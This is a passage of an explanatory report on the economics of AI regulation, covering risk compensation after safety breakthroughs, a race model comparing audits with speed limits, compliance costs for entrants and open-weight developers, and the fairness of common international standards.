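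Rules can also be too strict in Tsoy's model. Strict rules reduce profits, so specialists may decide not to use AI and the developer may leave the market. The model covers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, and assumes perfect enforcement. It doesn't cover catastrophic risks, for which driving a dangerous AI system out of the market might be the right result.

Most countries have specialist firms but no frontier developer, so the easiest rule for them to enforce is one that applies only to specialists. If Laufer and colleagues are right, such a rule can backfire. An agreement that sets minimum requirements for developers would help these countries more than another national rule for the hospitals and law firms that use the models.

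### Safer methods and riskier development

Sharing safety knowledge can also achieve less than people expect. If a new safeguard makes models safer, companies may use the extra margin to build more capable models or release them sooner, an effect economists call risk compensation.

Suppose the industry releases five major models a year, each with a 4% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18.5%. If a shared safeguard halves the risk from each model, but companies respond by releasing ten models a year, the yearly risk is 18.3%, almost the same as before.

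*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a similar effect in a competition between AI companies. Modeling Cooperation explains the effect in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Companies can make a more capable system by accepting more risk. A shared safety breakthrough makes any given level of capability safer, so each company can aim for more capability. Competition strengthens this response and can cancel out the breakthrough's benefit completely.

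Safety breakthroughs don't lead every company to take more risk. A company that already builds the most capable system it can, with little regard for safety, can't gain capability by taking more risk, so a breakthrough makes its system safer. A careful company has been holding back on capability, so it has room to take more risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore help least when companies are fairly careful, though a large enough one still reduces risk overall.

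In some versions of the model, a breakthrough even raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions. The model therefore gives little reason to keep safety research secret. It better supports combining shared knowledge with capability thresholds, which would require a company to add safeguards if it wants to build a more capable AI system.

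In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models what happens when developers accept common audits but no common limit on speed. Three developers compete during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three.

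In Gan's main scenario, the developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If every developer instead raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance would still be 53.6%. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

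Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow such a race, because it provides for audits and safety controls but does not limit the speed of development. Audits could still make development at a given speed safer.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example and chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. The model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI. An extra 51 months could seriously harm patients waiting for a treatment that AI could help discover, and a government would have to weigh that against the lower risk. The comparison between audits and speed limits is more useful than the exact numbers, but it still depends on the assumption that slower development gives safety research time to catch up.

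### Who gains and who loses

Large developers have the most to gain from replacing many standards with one. They sell in many countries, have staff to help write the standard, and can spread the cost of compliance over large revenues. They could also benefit from a limit on speed if it binds their rivals. In Gan's model, the common rule is defined as the one that gives the developers the highest combined payoff.

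For entrants, the number of standards can matter as much as their strictness. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year in each of five countries. The $10 million total is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for an entrant that earns $50 million. A single $2 million standard accepted in all five countries would cut the entrant's cost to 4% of revenue. But if large developers wrote a common standard that cost $20 million to meet, the entrant would be worse off than with five separate ones.

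Exempting small developers can protect new entrants. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation, because only a few very large companies could afford such training and compliance would be a small part of their costs. Belfield acknowledges that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. A small company could then train a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

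Companies that are behind may also be the most tempted to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. People playing a game are an imperfect guide to companies, but the result is a reason to base exemptions, where possible, on what a model can do and not just on its developer's size.

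Developers of open-weight models could lose the most from a badly written common standard. A developer that hosts its model can add filters and vet users, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters, and the developer can't take the weights back. A standard that required those safeguards would in effect ban open-weight models, including ones too weak to be dangerous. A standard based on capability would restrict only dangerous models.

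Openness might also reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and releasing a model's weights reveals only part of how it was made. Publishing findings would also help foreign rivals and, if they were dangerous, criminals.

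Countries without a say in the standard have little protection if the people writing it misjudge their needs. They may also find it hard to refuse the standard. Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. This would give governments a strong incentive to join, but a country that needed the chips might have to accept rules it had no part in writing.

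Even a fair vote doesn't solve this problem. In the five-country example, suppose all five split the cost of a single regime at level 5 equally. Each country's burden is its share of that cost plus its loss from poor fit. For the countries that prefer levels 4, 5 and 6, the burden would be 1.8, 0.8 and 1.8, compared with 4 each under separate regimes. They would outvote the other two, whose burden would be 9.8 each. The majority would gain 7.6 in total and the minority would lose 11.6, so the winners couldn't fully compensate the losers even by giving up their whole gain.
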